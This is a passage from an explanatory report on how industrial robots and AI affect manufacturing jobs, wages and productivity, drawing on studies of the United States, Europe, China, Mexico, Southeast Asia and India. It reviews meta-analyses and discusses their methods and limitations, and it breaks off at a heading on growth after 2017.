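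The résumés show real careers, but they are a poor sample of factory workers. *Career Values for Labor Markets*, the 2025 version of the paper, acknowledges that many blue-collar employers don't hire from résumés and that managers, engineers and finance staff are over-represented. The wage data are averages for each occupation and state, so a machinist who gets a raise without changing occupation appears to have made no progress. Economic trouble in car-making towns could also distort the estimated effect of robots, as it could in the regional studies of job losses.

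### Automation and American wage inequality

Since 1980, pay has grown much more slowly for Americans without a college degree than for graduates, and for some groups it has fallen. In *Automation and Rent Dissipation*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2024) estimate that automation accounts for 52% of the increase in wage inequality between groups of American workers from 1980 to 2016. The estimate covers robots, software and other machinery in every part of the economy, and it leaves out inequality among people in the same group.

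Their method builds on earlier work in which they divided the workforce into 500 groups by education, sex, age, race and whether people were born in the country. They estimated the share of each group's tasks that machines had taken over. This share was high if many of the group's members did routine jobs in industries where automation reduced labour's share of income. Groups with high shares had markedly worse wage growth. A model then adds indirect effects, such as displaced machinists competing with other workers for warehouse jobs.

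The newer work adds an explanation of why displaced workers lose so much. Some jobs pay more than the same person could earn elsewhere, for instance because of a union contract or an employer's wish to discourage staff from leaving. Economists call the difference a rent. Firms have most to gain from automating these jobs because labour costs them most there.

Suppose a factory pays a worker $27 an hour, a machine could do the same work for $25, and the worker's next-best job pays $20. If the firm installs the machine, it saves $2 an hour and the worker loses $7. The economy is $5 worse off, because it spends $25 on a machine to free up labour worth only $20 elsewhere. The worker's original wage is 35% above the next-best wage, which matches Acemoglu and Restrepo's estimate of the average premium in jobs that automation displaced.

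They estimate that lost rents account for 10 of the 52 percentage points, and lower demand for the affected groups' labour for the other 42. Lost rents also offset 60% to 90% of automation's productivity benefit. Cost savings from automation would have raised total factor productivity (output relative to all inputs combined) by 3% over the 36 years, but the actual gain was between 0.3% and 1.3%.

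Within the groups most exposed to automation, pay fell most for people whose earnings had been between the 70th and 95th percentiles of their group. Losses would follow this pattern if automation removed the best jobs available to people without a degree, such as unionised work in a car plant. Losing those jobs would also make pay within these groups more equal.

The Dutch finding that daily pay hardly fell is compatible with a large loss of rents if few people lost their jobs. A drop from $27 to $20 cuts a worker's pay by about a quarter, but if one worker in 25 took that cut, average pay would fall by only about 1%.

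Critics object that the timing of automation does not match the rise in inequality. From the late 1940s to the mid-1970s, measures of automation rose quickly while pay grew at a similar rate for rich and poor Americans. Those measures then fell between 1973 and 1995, and again after 2002, as inequality grew. A possible answer from the task model is that new tasks made up for displacement in the earlier period but not later. But if so, the shortage of new tasks, rather than automation, caused part of the inequality.

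Other changes also affect the same workers at the same time. Labour's share of an industry's income can fall because of imports, weaker unions or less competition between firms. Acemoglu and Restrepo use data on which industries adopted the technology to try to isolate the part that automation explains, but unions may also have been losing power in the industries that bought robots. Imports can also destroy well-paid factory jobs. Acemoglu and Restrepo cite earlier research in which lost rents (pay above what workers could earn elsewhere) explained 15% to 33% of the effect of trade on the pay gap between graduates and others.

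The estimate of wasted productivity also depends on assuming that the extra pay in a job is fixed. In the example, the worker would do better to accept just under $25 an hour than to lose the job and earn $20. If unions and employers commonly struck such bargains, firms would automate fewer of these jobs and the economy would waste less. Acemoglu and Restrepo acknowledge that in some models of bargaining, such agreements prevent the waste.

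They also compare groups across decades rather than following individuals, and most of the people in a group in 2016 were not in it in 1980. Changes in each group's membership could therefore explain some of the 52%, much as differences between firms' staff explained most of the apparent pay loss in the first Dutch estimates.

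## What the robot studies show when pooled

Estimates for the United States alone range from six jobs lost per robot to sixteen gained, so people on either side of the debate can find a study that supports them. A meta-analysis reduces this problem by collecting all the studies of a question that meet set criteria and analysing their results together. *Robots vs. Workers* (Guarascio, Piccirillo and Reljic, 2025) pools estimates for employment and wages, *Robots and wages* (Jurkat, Klump and Schneider, 2025) pools a larger set for wages, and *Do robots boost productivity?* (Schneider, 2025) pools estimates for productivity. All three find average effects close to zero, but that doesn't mean robots leave most workers unaffected.

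### Putting the estimates on one scale

One study reports jobs lost per robot, another the percentage growth of firms that bought robots, and nobody can average the two directly. Guarascio and colleagues and Schneider therefore convert each estimate into a partial correlation coefficient. This measures how closely two things move together after a study has adjusted for other factors, on a scale from −1 to 1:

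r = t / √(t² + df)

Here t is the estimate divided by its standard error, a measure of its uncertainty. The degrees of freedom, df, are roughly the number of observations minus the number of factors in the analysis. A study of 700 regions with a t of −3 gives a coefficient of −0.11, while a study of 50,000 firms with the same t gives −0.01. Schneider uses a rule of thumb in which 0.07 is a small effect, 0.17 moderate and 0.33 large.

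The conversion makes the studies comparable but discards their units, so you can't convert a pooled coefficient back into jobs per robot. The coefficient is also low whenever robots explain little of the overall variation, even if they have a large effect on the firms that install them. If 1% of firms buy robots and grow by 10% as a result, robots explain very little of the difference in growth among all firms. In Schneider's data, Graetz and Michaels's estimates average 0.14, which is small by the rule of thumb, but they imply that robots raised productivity by about 5% in 17 countries.

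### Testing for publication bias

Publication bias arises when results of a certain sign or strength are more likely to be published. Suppose robots had no effect on wages, but journals published only negative results at least twice as large as their standard error. A precise study with a standard error of 0.02 would need an estimate of −0.04 or lower, while an imprecise one with a standard error of 0.10 would need −0.20 or lower. Two studies that just met these thresholds would average −0.12, although the true effect is zero.

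Without such selection, imprecise estimates should scatter evenly on both sides of the precise ones. Researchers test for this by fitting a line through the published results:

estimate = b₀ + b₁ × standard error

The slope, b₁, shows whether less precise estimates tend to be higher or lower than more precise ones. The intercept, b₀, is the result the line predicts for a perfectly precise study, so it is used as the corrected average. In the example, the slope is −2 and the intercept equals the true effect, zero.

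Less precise estimates can lean one way for reasons other than selective publication. A regional study has a few hundred observations and a firm study may have many thousands, so regional estimates are usually less precise. If regions lose more jobs than adopting firms do, the test could show a bias even if every result had been published. Comparing several estimates from the same study avoids much of this problem, because they usually concern the same kind of unit.

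### Average effects on jobs and wages

Guarascio and colleagues searched for studies published in English between 2010 and 2022. They kept 33 studies of employment, 19 of which also covered wages, and left out research on AI. The detailed results here come from the working-paper version, Guarascio, Piccirillo and Reljic's *Will robot replace workers?* (2024). The ranges in the table cover different correction methods.

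| Meta-analysis | Outcome | Studies | Estimates | Simple average | Corrected average | Results favoured in publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guarascio and colleagues | Employment | 33 | 644 | −0.02 | −0.01 to +0.02 | no clear sign |
| Guarascio and colleagues | Wages | 19 | 195 | −0.03 | −0.03 to +0.09 | negative |
| Jurkat and colleagues | Wages | 55 | 2,468 | near zero | near zero | negative, in US research |
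| Schneider | Productivity | 85 | 1,849 | +0.09 | 0.00 to +0.04 | positive |

Less precise estimates of the effect on employment are not clearly skewed toward job gains or losses. Guarascio and colleagues find this unsurprising, because theory allows robots to create or destroy jobs and researchers can publish either result. In a master's thesis at the University of Canterbury, Tier also found no meaningful average effect on employment and no publication bias.

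The evidence of bias in wage research is mixed. Three of the six versions of Guarascio and colleagues' main test show a significant bias towards negative results, including the version that compares estimates from the same study. The bias is much weaker when precise estimates are given more weight. Jurkat and colleagues, who use more than twelve times as many estimates, find little bias overall but a preference for negative results in studies of the United States.

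### Where the results are worse

Employment results are worse for the United States. Guarascio and colleagues find that American coefficients are about 0.17 lower than comparable ones from developed countries outside the European Union, or 0.10 lower when more precise estimates get more weight. This fits the contrast between the American and German regional studies. However, selective publication could account for part of the gap if negative results on American jobs are more likely to be published, as they are for American wages.

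Pooling also can't correct an error that many studies share. Guarascio and colleagues warn that researchers often copy the most influential papers, including *Robots and Jobs*, and reuse their instrumental variables. If a slump in the car industry distorted the original American estimate, it could in the same way distort ten studies that copy it, and their agreement would look like independent confirmation.

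The adverse results for manufacturing and middle-skilled workers concern wages. Manufacturing estimates are about 0.10 lower than others, and Jurkat, Klump and Schneider's 2023 preprint, *Robots and Wages*, also reports more negative results for manufacturing. Their published article, however, finds no economically significant wage effect for any group of workers. The result for middle-skilled workers is suggestive at best. Estimates for this group are 0.23 lower, but the gap shrinks to 0.04 when Guarascio and colleagues compare estimates only within the same study. Guarascio and colleagues also use 17 characteristics to explain differences among just 19 wage studies, so they could easily find patterns that are due to chance.

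Results depend about as much on the method as on the country studied. Employment estimates from simple regressions are about 0.08 more positive than those from instrumental variables and other methods, as expected if growing firms are more likely to buy robots. The 2023 preprint finds that wage results are more positive in studies that cover only people who stay employed in the same sector, which leaves out the people likely to have lost most.

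Guarascio and colleagues also find that employment effects are more negative in the long run than in the short run, although economists usually expect labour markets to recover with time. This is only a weak reason to doubt that the American effect has turned positive, because the difference is no longer statistically significant when more precise estimates get more weight.

### How a near-zero average can hide large effects

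Suppose a factory has 30 production workers and 70 technicians, engineers and office staff, all on the same pay. Robots lower the production workers' pay by 7% and raise everyone else's by 3%. The average change is

(30 × −7% + 70 × 3%) / 100 = 0

A study of average pay at this factory would correctly find no effect, even though every worker's pay changed. Acemoglu et al. found a milder version of this pattern in the Netherlands, where workers whose tasks robots can do fell behind their colleagues. Researchers who pool studies can look for such differences only where the original studies report results for separate groups. Most of the studies Guarascio and colleagues collected focus on the overall effect.

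Pooling can also hide differences between places. If robots eliminate jobs in one country and add as many in another, the pooled average is zero, which describes neither country. That average would be a poor guide for a government deciding whether to help workers in a particular car town.

Averaging across firms, industries and regions causes a different problem, because the studies measure different effects. A firm study measures whether a company that buys robots grows. An industry study also counts the jobs that competitors lose, and a regional study adds the effects on local shops and services. In the French study of robot buyers, hours rose 10.9% at the firms that bought robots, while jobs fell 3.2% across the industry. Averaging the two gives about +4%, which measures neither the effect on those firms nor the effect on the industry.

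Giving more weight to precise estimates doesn't solve this. The most precise come from very large samples, including one study of nearly 800,000 firms and another of nearly 900,000 workers, while Acemoglu and Restrepo's study had only 722 commuting zones. A precision-weighted average therefore mainly reflects what happens to individual firms and workers, and gives less weight to losses that spread through a local economy.

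Guarascio and colleagues conclude that fears of widespread technological unemployment are exaggerated or lack empirical support so far. The pooled evidence makes it unlikely that robots have caused large job losses everywhere they have spread, but it is much weaker evidence about whether particular occupations, such as welding, or particular towns, such as Saginaw, have been harmed.

### A small gain in productivity

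The productivity effect can restore jobs only if robots raise productivity, and most published studies report that they do. Of the estimates Schneider collected, 57% are positive and statistically significant, and only 3% are significantly negative.

The gain almost disappears after adjustment. The simple average of 0.09 falls to 0.01 when precise estimates count for more. Schneider's preferred version also stops studies with many estimates from dominating, which matters because one study supplied 549 of the 1,849 estimates. In that version, correcting for publication bias lowers the average further to 0.007, a tenth of the threshold for a small effect.

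Schneider's evidence of publication bias is much stronger than the evidence in wage research. The bias towards positive results is severe by the usual standard and just as strong among estimates from the same study. Published results also cluster just above the threshold for statistical significance. By one model's estimate, significantly positive results are almost 20 times as likely to be published as significantly negative ones. Another version's estimate is about six times, with a wide margin of error. The corrected gain stays very small for both labour and total factor productivity, and in studies from the highest-ranked journals.

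Schneider works for VDMA, the German machinery industry's association, but writes in a personal capacity. An industry that sells robots is unlikely to welcome this result, so any conflict of interest should make it more credible.

Estimates based mainly on data from after 2007 are smaller than earlier ones, even though robots kept spreading and improving. Schneider takes this as a sign of diminishing returns, since firms probably automated the easiest tasks first. Robots' effect on the whole economy is also limited because few firms use them. According to figures Schneider cites, only 1.55% of all German plants and about 8% of manufacturing plants had robots in 2018.

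Another possible explanation is that the benefits arrive slowly. Steam power's contribution to economic growth peaked roughly a century after its invention, and firms may need years to retrain staff and reorganise production around robots. But if delay were the main reason, later estimates would probably be larger than earlier ones. Some firms have also automated too much. Elon Musk admitted in 2018 that "excessive automation at Tesla was a mistake" after the company put too many robots on the Model 3 assembly line.

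### Can growth restore the lost jobs?

The International Federation of Robotics argues that robots raise output and can ultimately support employment and wages. In the example plant from the task model, where robots cut the unit cost by 4%, keeping all 100 jobs required sales to rise by about 5.5% for every 1% fall in price. If robots had cut the unit cost by only 1%, sales would have had to rise by 22% for every 1% fall in price, which almost certainly could not happen across a whole industry.

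The fall in prices that Graetz and Michaels found is also uncertain. Schneider reports that when Bekhtiar and colleagues (2024) repeated the analysis for only the industries that use many robots, the productivity gain halved and the fall in prices was no longer statistically significant. Schneider also cites research finding that robots mainly raised productivity and profits at firms that were already the most productive. Workers may not share fully in the gains. Oleš, Prettner and colleagues (2026), in *Robots and the Wedge between Wages and Productivity*, present a model in which more robots widen the gap between productivity and wages.

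The small productivity gain is also hard to reconcile with the view that robots have displaced workers on a large scale. If robots took over a fifth of a plant's work and output stayed the same, 80 people would make what 100 used to make, and output per worker would rise by 25%. Rises of that size across many firms or industries should be visible in the pooled results. Either robots have displaced fewer workers than in this example, or output and employment have grown together, as they did at the Finnish firms that won grants.

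These results give little reason to expect cheaper goods to bring back the jobs that robots eliminate across an industry. Replacement jobs are more likely to come from new tasks or other sectors, as in the German counties where service jobs grew while factory jobs declined.

These results don't settle how AI will affect manufacturing jobs, because Guarascio and colleagues and Schneider both excluded it. *The Impact of Generative AI on Productivity* (Coupé and Wu, 2025), an early meta-analysis, estimates an average productivity gain of 17% across a wide range of tasks and sectors, but a 17% gain on one task, such as writing repair instructions, won't raise a factory's output by the same percentage.

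## Industrialising countries: China, Mexico and others

Most research on robots and jobs comes from rich countries, where a displaced factory worker can often find a service job or live on benefits for a while. In poorer countries, the alternative to factory work is often farming or informal work, which means work without a contract or social insurance. Losing a factory job there, or never getting one, can therefore harm a worker more. Poorer countries also face competition from robots abroad, which can make goods that these countries used to export.

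### Why factory jobs matter more in poorer countries

People who leave farms for urban factories usually become much more productive without much more education. Factories can also sell abroad, so they can grow faster than local incomes. Few services offer both advantages. Finance and computing mostly hire skilled people, while shops and repair stalls depend on what local customers can afford. Aaditya Mattoo, the World Bank's chief economist for East Asia and the Pacific, told the World Bank (2025) that labour-intensive export growth had lifted a billion people in East Asia out of poverty in three decades.

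As a country gets richer, the share of its workers in manufacturing normally rises and then falls. *Premature Deindustrialization* (Rodrik, 2015) shows, with data on 42 countries since about 1950, that the fall now begins at much lower incomes. In Britain, Sweden and Italy, the share peaked at an income of around $14,000 per person, in 1990 dollars. In India and many countries in sub-Saharan Africa, it seems to have peaked at around $700. Rodrik judged these turning points by eye, but a statistical comparison also shows that, since 1990, the share has peaked at about a third of the income at which it peaked before.

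Manufacturing's share of employment is peaking at a lower level as well as earlier. After adjusting for income and population, Rodrik finds that the average country's share of workers in manufacturing was 8.8 percentage points lower after 2000 than in the 1960s. Latin America lost the most, while Asian countries and other successful exporters of manufactured goods largely avoided losses.

Robots at home are an unlikely cause. In a large rich country, higher factory productivity lowers prices, and factories shed workers if customers don't buy enough extra goods. A small country sells at the world price, so its factories can become more productive and still sell everything they make. In Rodrik's model, what happens to manufacturing's share of jobs in such a country depends on the sign of this sum:

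productivity growth in factories − productivity growth elsewhere + change in the relative world price of manufactured goods

Suppose productivity grows by 3% a year in factories and 1% in the rest of the economy. If the world price of manufactured goods stays the same relative to other prices, manufacturing's share of jobs rises. If that relative price falls by 4% a year, the fall outweighs the factories' 2-point lead in productivity growth, and the share falls. A country can therefore lose factory jobs when machines installed only in foreign factories lower the world price.

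Rodrik thinks trade contributed more than technology to manufacturing's early decline in developing countries, partly because many of them opened their markets to imports that their own factories could not match. Robots probably explain little of this decline, since the data end in 2012, before much of the growth in robot numbers. But robots could worsen the decline by lowering world prices further.

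### Chinese workers as robots spread

China had few industrial robots before 2010 and then installed them very quickly, with help from the state. *How Do Workers Adjust to Robots?* (Giuntella, Lu and Wang, 2024) studies the first years of this expansion. It follows 7,098 people who had wage jobs outside farming in 2010, using a national household survey repeated every two years until 2016.

They estimated each city's exposure to robots from its mix of industries in 2000, as in the American regional studies, and used robot growth in nine European countries as the instrumental variable. Like the Dutch researchers, they compared the same people at different times. The table shows the effect of a one-standard-deviation rise in exposure, which is roughly a typical difference between cities and years.

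| Outcome | Effect | Sample average |
|---|---|---|
| Employed | −5.4 percentage points (about −7%) | 81% |
| Unemployed | +4.3 percentage points | 9.4% |
| Out of the labour force | +1.2 percentage points (participation about −1%) | 9.5% |
| Hourly earnings, if employed | −8% | 19.6 yuan |
| Monthly hours, if employed | +8% | 220 hours |
| Annual earnings, if employed | no significant change | 30,483 yuan |

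The fall in participation is the least certain of these results, because chance alone would produce an estimate this large about one time in ten. It becomes statistically significant when Giuntella and colleagues compare only the first and last surveys.

People who kept their jobs worked 8% longer, or about 18 more hours a month, for roughly the same annual pay, so their jobs got worse. Giuntella and colleagues suggest that people worked longer to make up for lower hourly pay. But hourly pay here is earnings divided by hours, so it would also have fallen if employers lengthened shifts without raising monthly wages, which may be what happened. The evidence on pay and hours is weaker than the evidence on employment, because it relies on people's own reports and ends in 2014. A technical fault in the 2016 survey lost the incomes of everyone who had not changed jobs.

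Employment fell most among less educated workers, by about 9% for people with no more than a middle school education and 3.5% for those who had finished high school. It did not change significantly for people with at least three years of college. Employment fell by about 9% among workers aged 45 to 59, compared with 5% among younger workers. Men lost more jobs and more hourly pay than women, while women's hours rose more.

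The same rise in exposure increased the share of 16- to 24-year-olds who had taken technical or work-related training in the past year by 4.2 percentage points, from an average of 3.4%. Workers over 45 did not train more, but more of them retired early. Across all ages, the share who had trained rose by 1.1 points, about a fifth the size of the fall in employment. This training includes language, accounting and driving certificates, and the study does not show whether it led to better jobs.

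The study's main limitation is that everyone in its sample already had a wage job in 2010, so it misses factory jobs that later went to school leavers or former farmers. It is good evidence that robots harmed existing workers, but it can't show whether Chinese factories employed fewer people in total. One strength is that its result depends less on the car industry than the American one does. Electronics has the most weight, and the findings are similar when Giuntella and colleagues leave out either industry.

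Subsidies may have made the effects worse. According to Giuntella and colleagues, Guangdong province alone promised $150 billion for industrial robots and automation centres. A subsidy can lead a firm to buy a robot that would save it little or no money at full price. This is "so-so" automation in the task model.

The World Bank's more recent *Future Jobs* (2025) gives a more optimistic picture of the region. Worldwide, manufacturing's share of employment tends to rise early in robot adoption and then fall. *Future Jobs* reports that in developing East Asia and the Pacific, a group that includes China, industry's share has kept rising even as countries have added more robots. This regional pattern is only a correlation and might not hold for China. But it is compatible with the household survey if new factory jobs went to people who were not in the 2010 sample.

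### How American robots cost Mexico orders

Suppose an American company pays $10, including shipping, for each wiring harness that workers in Mexico assemble. Assembling it with robots in Ohio costs $12, so the work stays in Mexico. If better robots cut that cost to $9, the company may bring the work home or place its next order in Ohio. Either way, the Mexican plant loses business, even though it has no robots.

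Mexico is especially exposed to this kind of competition because many of its factories assemble American parts for sale back to the United States. By 2002, these plants, called maquiladoras, employed 28% of Mexico's manufacturing workers. *Robots and Reshoring* (Faber, 2020) compares 1,805 Mexican local labour markets between 1990 and 2015. It treats a market as more exposed to American robots if its export plants worked in industries where American factories used more robots and had relied more on Mexican imports.

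Over the 25 years, the share of working-age people with a job grew by 0.43 percentage points less in an area with average exposure than in an area with no exposure. For the whole country, this implies about 270,000 fewer jobs, or slightly more than one for each robot installed in the United States. All of the effect came after 2000, when robots were improving and spreading faster. Machine operators with little education lost the most.

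Several checks support the result. Between 1970 and 1990, employment in the exposed areas had followed a similar trend to employment elsewhere, and the effect remains when Faber excludes any single industry, including cars. Mexican exports to the United States also fell in the affected industries. The national total is less certain because it depends on the assumption that cheaper goods created few jobs elsewhere in Mexico.

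Artuc, Christiaensen and Winkler (2019), in *Does Automation in Rich Countries Hurt Developing Ones?*, also found that American robots reduced Mexican export growth. One more robot per thousand American workers lowered growth in Mexican exports per worker to the United States by 6.7%. The United States added about half a robot per thousand workers between 2004 and 2014. In contrast to the first study, they found no effect on Mexican wage employment, either overall or in manufacturing, where opposing effects cancelled out.

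The two studies' results may differ because Faber classifies places by their industries in 1990, before robots mattered, while Artuc and colleagues use data from 2000 and 2004, when some export plants may already have closed or moved elsewhere. The evidence that American robots reduced Mexico's exports is therefore stronger than the evidence that they reduced its total employment.

### When robots increase imports from poorer countries

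Robots in rich countries can also bring poorer countries more orders. A factory that automates and sells more needs more parts, some of which it buys abroad. Bastos, Artuc and Rijkers (2020), in *Robots, Tasks, and Trade*, examined about two decades of trade between rich and poorer countries. A 10% rise in robots per worker in a rich country's industry increased the country's imports from poorer countries in that industry by 6.1%, mainly through purchases of parts and components.

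The industry's exports to poorer countries rose even more, by 11.8%. Poorer countries therefore sold more but also bought more from their automated competitors, and rich countries' net imports from them fell by 5.7%. A Thai supplier of motor parts might gain, while a Thai company that makes finished pumps for the local market could lose customers to imports.

This distinction may explain much of the apparent conflict with the Mexican results. Maquiladoras mostly assemble parts, work that robots can take over, whereas the gains from trade go mainly to parts makers. Faber also notes that in an earlier version of the trade study, imports from poorer countries did not rise in the results for the United States alone. Faber cites research showing that foreign robots reduced factory employment in Brazil by cutting exports of finished goods.

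Bastos and colleagues also modelled the wider effects. In their simulations, robots in rich countries make people in poorer countries better off on average and may raise their wages, thanks to cheaper goods and demand for parts. But the model assumes that workers can move freely between industries. A machine operator whose plant closes in Ciudad Juárez can't necessarily get a job making components in another state, so some towns could suffer lasting losses even if people gain on average.

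### Job gains in Viet Nam and its neighbours

Low wages delay automation. The World Bank's *Future Jobs* compares the cost of a robot with the wages it would save, and finds that in lower-income countries robots pay for themselves only in industries, such as rubber and plastics, that can use simple, cheap ones. Car-making robots are the most expensive, and only the higher-wage countries in East Asia and the Pacific use them widely. Cambodia and Myanmar have plenty of routine factory work that robots could do, but wages there are too low for automation to be worthwhile.

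Arias, Fukuzawa and colleagues (2025), in *Future Jobs*, estimate that between 2018 and 2022 robots displaced 1.4 million low-skilled formal workers in Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines, Thailand and Viet Nam, or 3.3% of such workers. Over the same period, higher output helped create about 2 million formal jobs for skilled workers. The net gain was about 600,000 jobs, but this was little help to displaced workers who could not do the new work. Many of those who lost formal jobs probably took informal ones.

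The most detailed evidence comes from Viet Nam, where the number of robots per thousand factory workers grew more than thirtyfold between 2010 and 2022, to about eight. *Industrial Automation and Jobs in an Emerging Economy* (Arias, César and colleagues, 2026) compared districts from 2014 to 2020 and found that one more robot per thousand workers raised a district's employment by 6% to 9% and its hourly wages by 2% to 4%. Services and construction grew too.

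The share of people with a job did not change, because skilled workers moved into the districts with robots. Low-skilled workers in routine manual jobs lost formal work there, and either took informal jobs or moved to districts with fewer robots. Some of the gain in districts with robots therefore came at the expense of other districts, and the estimates don't show how many jobs robots added nationally.

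The employment estimate implies 60 to 90 extra jobs for each robot, far more than the savings from one machine could pay for. Arias and colleagues attribute the growth to exports. Foreign-owned companies led the adoption of robots, and customers abroad bought the extra output. But a company that opens an electronics plant brings robots and jobs at the same time, and in these years many companies were moving production from China to Viet Nam because of rising trade tensions. The researchers use worldwide trends in robot adoption to separate the effect of robots from the effect of these moves. This method works only if the moves did not favour the industries that were automating fastest, and they may well have favoured electronics, one of those industries.

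The results for China and Viet Nam are less contradictory than they look, because the Chinese study follows people who already had jobs, while the Vietnamese one counts everyone working in a district, including newcomers. In both countries, less educated workers lost out, while better educated ones either gained or avoided harm. Viet Nam is also a small producer that exports a great deal, so its factories could expand by taking a little of the world market. This would be harder for China because it already produces so much.

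### AI in East Asian and Indian factories

Researchers have much less evidence on AI. The World Bank says it is too early to estimate AI's effect on jobs in East Asia. Arias, Fukuzawa and colleagues calculate that AI could complement the work in about 10% of the region's jobs, compared with 30% in advanced economies, because a smaller share of workers there do non-routine work with information. This share is relatively high in China and Malaysia, which may be better placed to benefit. According to the government newspaper Báo Chính phủ, the International Labour Organization found no clear sign that openings for young, highly educated workers in Viet Nam declined between 2022 and 2024 in sectors exposed to AI, though this finding is not specific to factories.

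India matters because many of its people still work on farms or informally, and its manufacturing employment seems to have peaked early. Ravindran, Srividhya and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India*, describe Hyundai's plant near Chennai, which uses AI to help inspect car bodies during assembly. They classify this as work in which AI does most of the routine checking and people validate the results. They also describe a partnership between their institute, IIT Madras, and a Tamil Nadu programme to build cheap inspection and fault-detection tools for small manufacturers.

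These examples show that some Indian factories use AI, but they do not show what happened to the inspectors. Ravindran and colleagues say their cases are illustrative rather than representative, and they call for more research on India's labour market. Their institute helps develop the tools, so it has some interest in encouraging firms to adopt them.

The Indian examples suggest that AI may affect the jobs of quality inspectors in low-wage factories before robots affect those of the assemblers beside them. Low wages protect workers less from inspection software that runs on a camera and an ordinary computer than from a robot that costs tens of thousands of dollars to buy and more to install.

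### How the gains divide between countries

Countries that make robots gain profits and engineering jobs from selling them, wherever the robots are used. Germany, Japan and South Korea have long benefited in this way, and China's government wants China to join them. A country that buys robots keeps part of the money spent on them, because local specialists do much of the installation and programming.

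Countries that use robots gain most when their factories can sell the extra output abroad, as Viet Nam's did. Even in Viet Nam, the gains went mainly to skilled workers, and some of the profits probably went to foreign owners. Governments can encourage too much automation by taxing machines more lightly than labour, which the World Bank says can lower employment.

Countries that compete on cheap labour have the most to lose, especially those that assemble finished goods, because they compete directly with robots. Those that make parts may receive more orders as their customers automate. The poorest countries, which still have little industry, may be in the hardest position. Their low wages keep robots out of their own factories, but robots elsewhere reduce the advantage those wages give. Cheaper imports do not replace the factory jobs that their farm workers might have had.

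## Plants that use AI: productivity, headcount and location

The most detailed study of factories that use AI, *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025), used two Census Bureau surveys to compare US factories with different amounts of AI. It found that AI at first lowered productivity and headcount, mostly at older plants, and that early adopters later grew slightly faster than other firms.

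### Two surveys and two adoption rates

The main survey went to a sample of American factories in 2021. The analysis covers about 28,500 of them, which on average had about 170 workers and were 29 years old. A second data set covers about 55,000 manufacturing firms. It links their answers about AI use in 2017 to production data from 2012 and 2017 and to their later growth.

AI use is harder to measure than robot use because AI often comes inside other software or equipment. A plant manager might know that the maintenance software uses AI without knowing what kind. McElheran and colleagues therefore asked both which activities used AI and which specific technologies were in use. The six activities were production scheduling, quality control, maintenance, logistics, sales forecasting, and environmental and safety compliance. The technologies included machine vision, speech recognition, automated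 guided vehicles and AI-enabled robots.

In 2021, 23% of plants used AI by the broad definition, which includes plants that answered yes to either set of survey questions. The share was 13% by the narrow definition, which uses only the questions about technologies, as the 2017 survey did. Most plants relied on AI very little. On average across all plants, AI covered 8% of production by the broad definition and 2% by the narrow one.

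The survey covered predictive analytics separately, meaning statistical models that forecast from past data but do not learn on their own. Nearly 65% of plants used these models, so counting them as AI would have put most American factories among AI users.

Managers most often cited cost (43%) as the reason they had not used AI or had delayed it, followed by having no use for it (28%) and lacking AI expertise (12%). The study's largest estimates depend on the answer about expertise.

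### Three estimates of the effect on productivity

Plants that use more AI produce more, but mainly because they are bigger. In a simple regression, plants whose AI use is one standard deviation higher have about 10% more value added. The gap disappears once McElheran and colleagues adjust for size and industry. When they also adjust for management, education, other digital technology and the value of the plant's equipment, total factor productivity is 1.33% lower where AI use is higher.

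Well-run plants are probably quicker to adopt AI, which would hide part of the loss. But the loss could also be overstated, because some struggling plants may have turned to AI for help. Plants that used more AI in 2021 had, if anything, been less productive in 2019.

The second estimate therefore uses an instrumental variable: whether the manager named a lack of AI expertise as an obstacle. Plants whose managers did not name it used more AI. If AI expertise affects productivity only through the use of AI, the productivity gap between these plants and the others reveals AI's effect. The estimate is −0.587 in logarithms, which converts to a percentage as follows:

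exp(−0.587) − 1 = −0.44

Total factor productivity thus falls by 44% for each standard deviation of AI use.

The third estimate compares each firm in the second data set in 2017 with the same firm in 2012, assuming that hardly any manufacturer used AI in 2012. This removes the effect of lasting differences between firms, such as location. Productivity fell by about 2% per standard deviation of AI use, and sales and profits also fell. Firms that ran into trouble and adopted AI in the same five years could still distort the result.

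### Why 44% is not the typical loss

Plants that did not report a lack of expertise used only 0.083 standard deviations more AI than plants that did, and their total factor productivity was about 5% lower. To estimate the effect of a one-standard-deviation increase in AI use, the researchers in effect divide the productivity gap by 0.083, which multiplies both the gap and any error in it by twelve.

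The estimate also reflects only plants that would use AI if they had the expertise but not otherwise, about 3% of the sample. It excludes plants that expect so much from AI that they would hire experts to get it, and plants that would not use it even if they had the experts. The plants it reflects were 60% less likely than average to be highly digitalised, so many of them may have lacked good data for the AI to learn from. They were also less likely to share a site with company headquarters, where managers could have helped with the change.

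The instrument may be flawed. A manager who complains of missing AI expertise has probably considered AI seriously, and may run a better plant than one who has never thought about it. Plants without the complaint would then be less productive for reasons unrelated to AI. McElheran and colleagues looked for this productivity gap at two kinds of plant where expertise made no difference to AI use: job shops, which make small custom batches, and plants owned by single-plant firms. They found almost no gap, which is reassuring, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule out one as large as in the full sample.

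The figure has also changed between versions of the study. MIT Sloan's *The ‘productivity paradox’ of AI adoption in manufacturing firms* reports a loss of about 60 percentage points, which comes from an earlier draft. Since all three methods show a loss, AI probably lowered productivity at first, but 1% or 2% is a much better estimate of the loss at an ordinary plant than 44%.

### Fewer workers, more robots and more unfinished goods

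McElheran and colleagues used the same instrument to estimate AI's short-run effect on jobs, robots, stocks and profits. The table's last column shows their estimates. The middle column shows these estimates multiplied by 0.083, which gives the approximate gap between plants that did not report a lack of expertise and plants that did.

| Outcome | Approximate gap between the plants | Estimate per standard deviation of AI use |
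|---|---|---|
| Total factor productivity | −5% | −44% |
| Number of workers | −4.5% | −43% |
| Industrial robots | +3% | +51% |
| Increase in stocks of unfinished goods | +$0.2 million | +$2.9 million |
| Profit | −$0.9 million | −$11.3 million |

A gap of 4.5% is about eight workers at a plant of average size. The cautions about the 44% also apply to the job losses, so the direction of the estimate is more reliable than its size. Still, the result contrasts with the event studies of robots, in which plants that automated usually gained workers.

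The rise in robots suggests that factories often install AI and robots together, perhaps because faster decisions at one point on a production line require faster machines at the next. Robots may therefore have taken over some of the work that the estimates attribute to AI. If so, research on robots is relevant even to AI that doesn't move anything itself.

Unfinished goods also piled up. Many American factories practise lean production, which keeps stocks low so that problems show up quickly. A plant reorganising around AI may need larger stocks between production steps until the new system works reliably.

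The surveys contain no data on individual workers, so McElheran and colleagues can't tell whether the lost jobs belonged to inspectors, assemblers or planners, whether these people found other work, or what it paid.

### Growth after 2017

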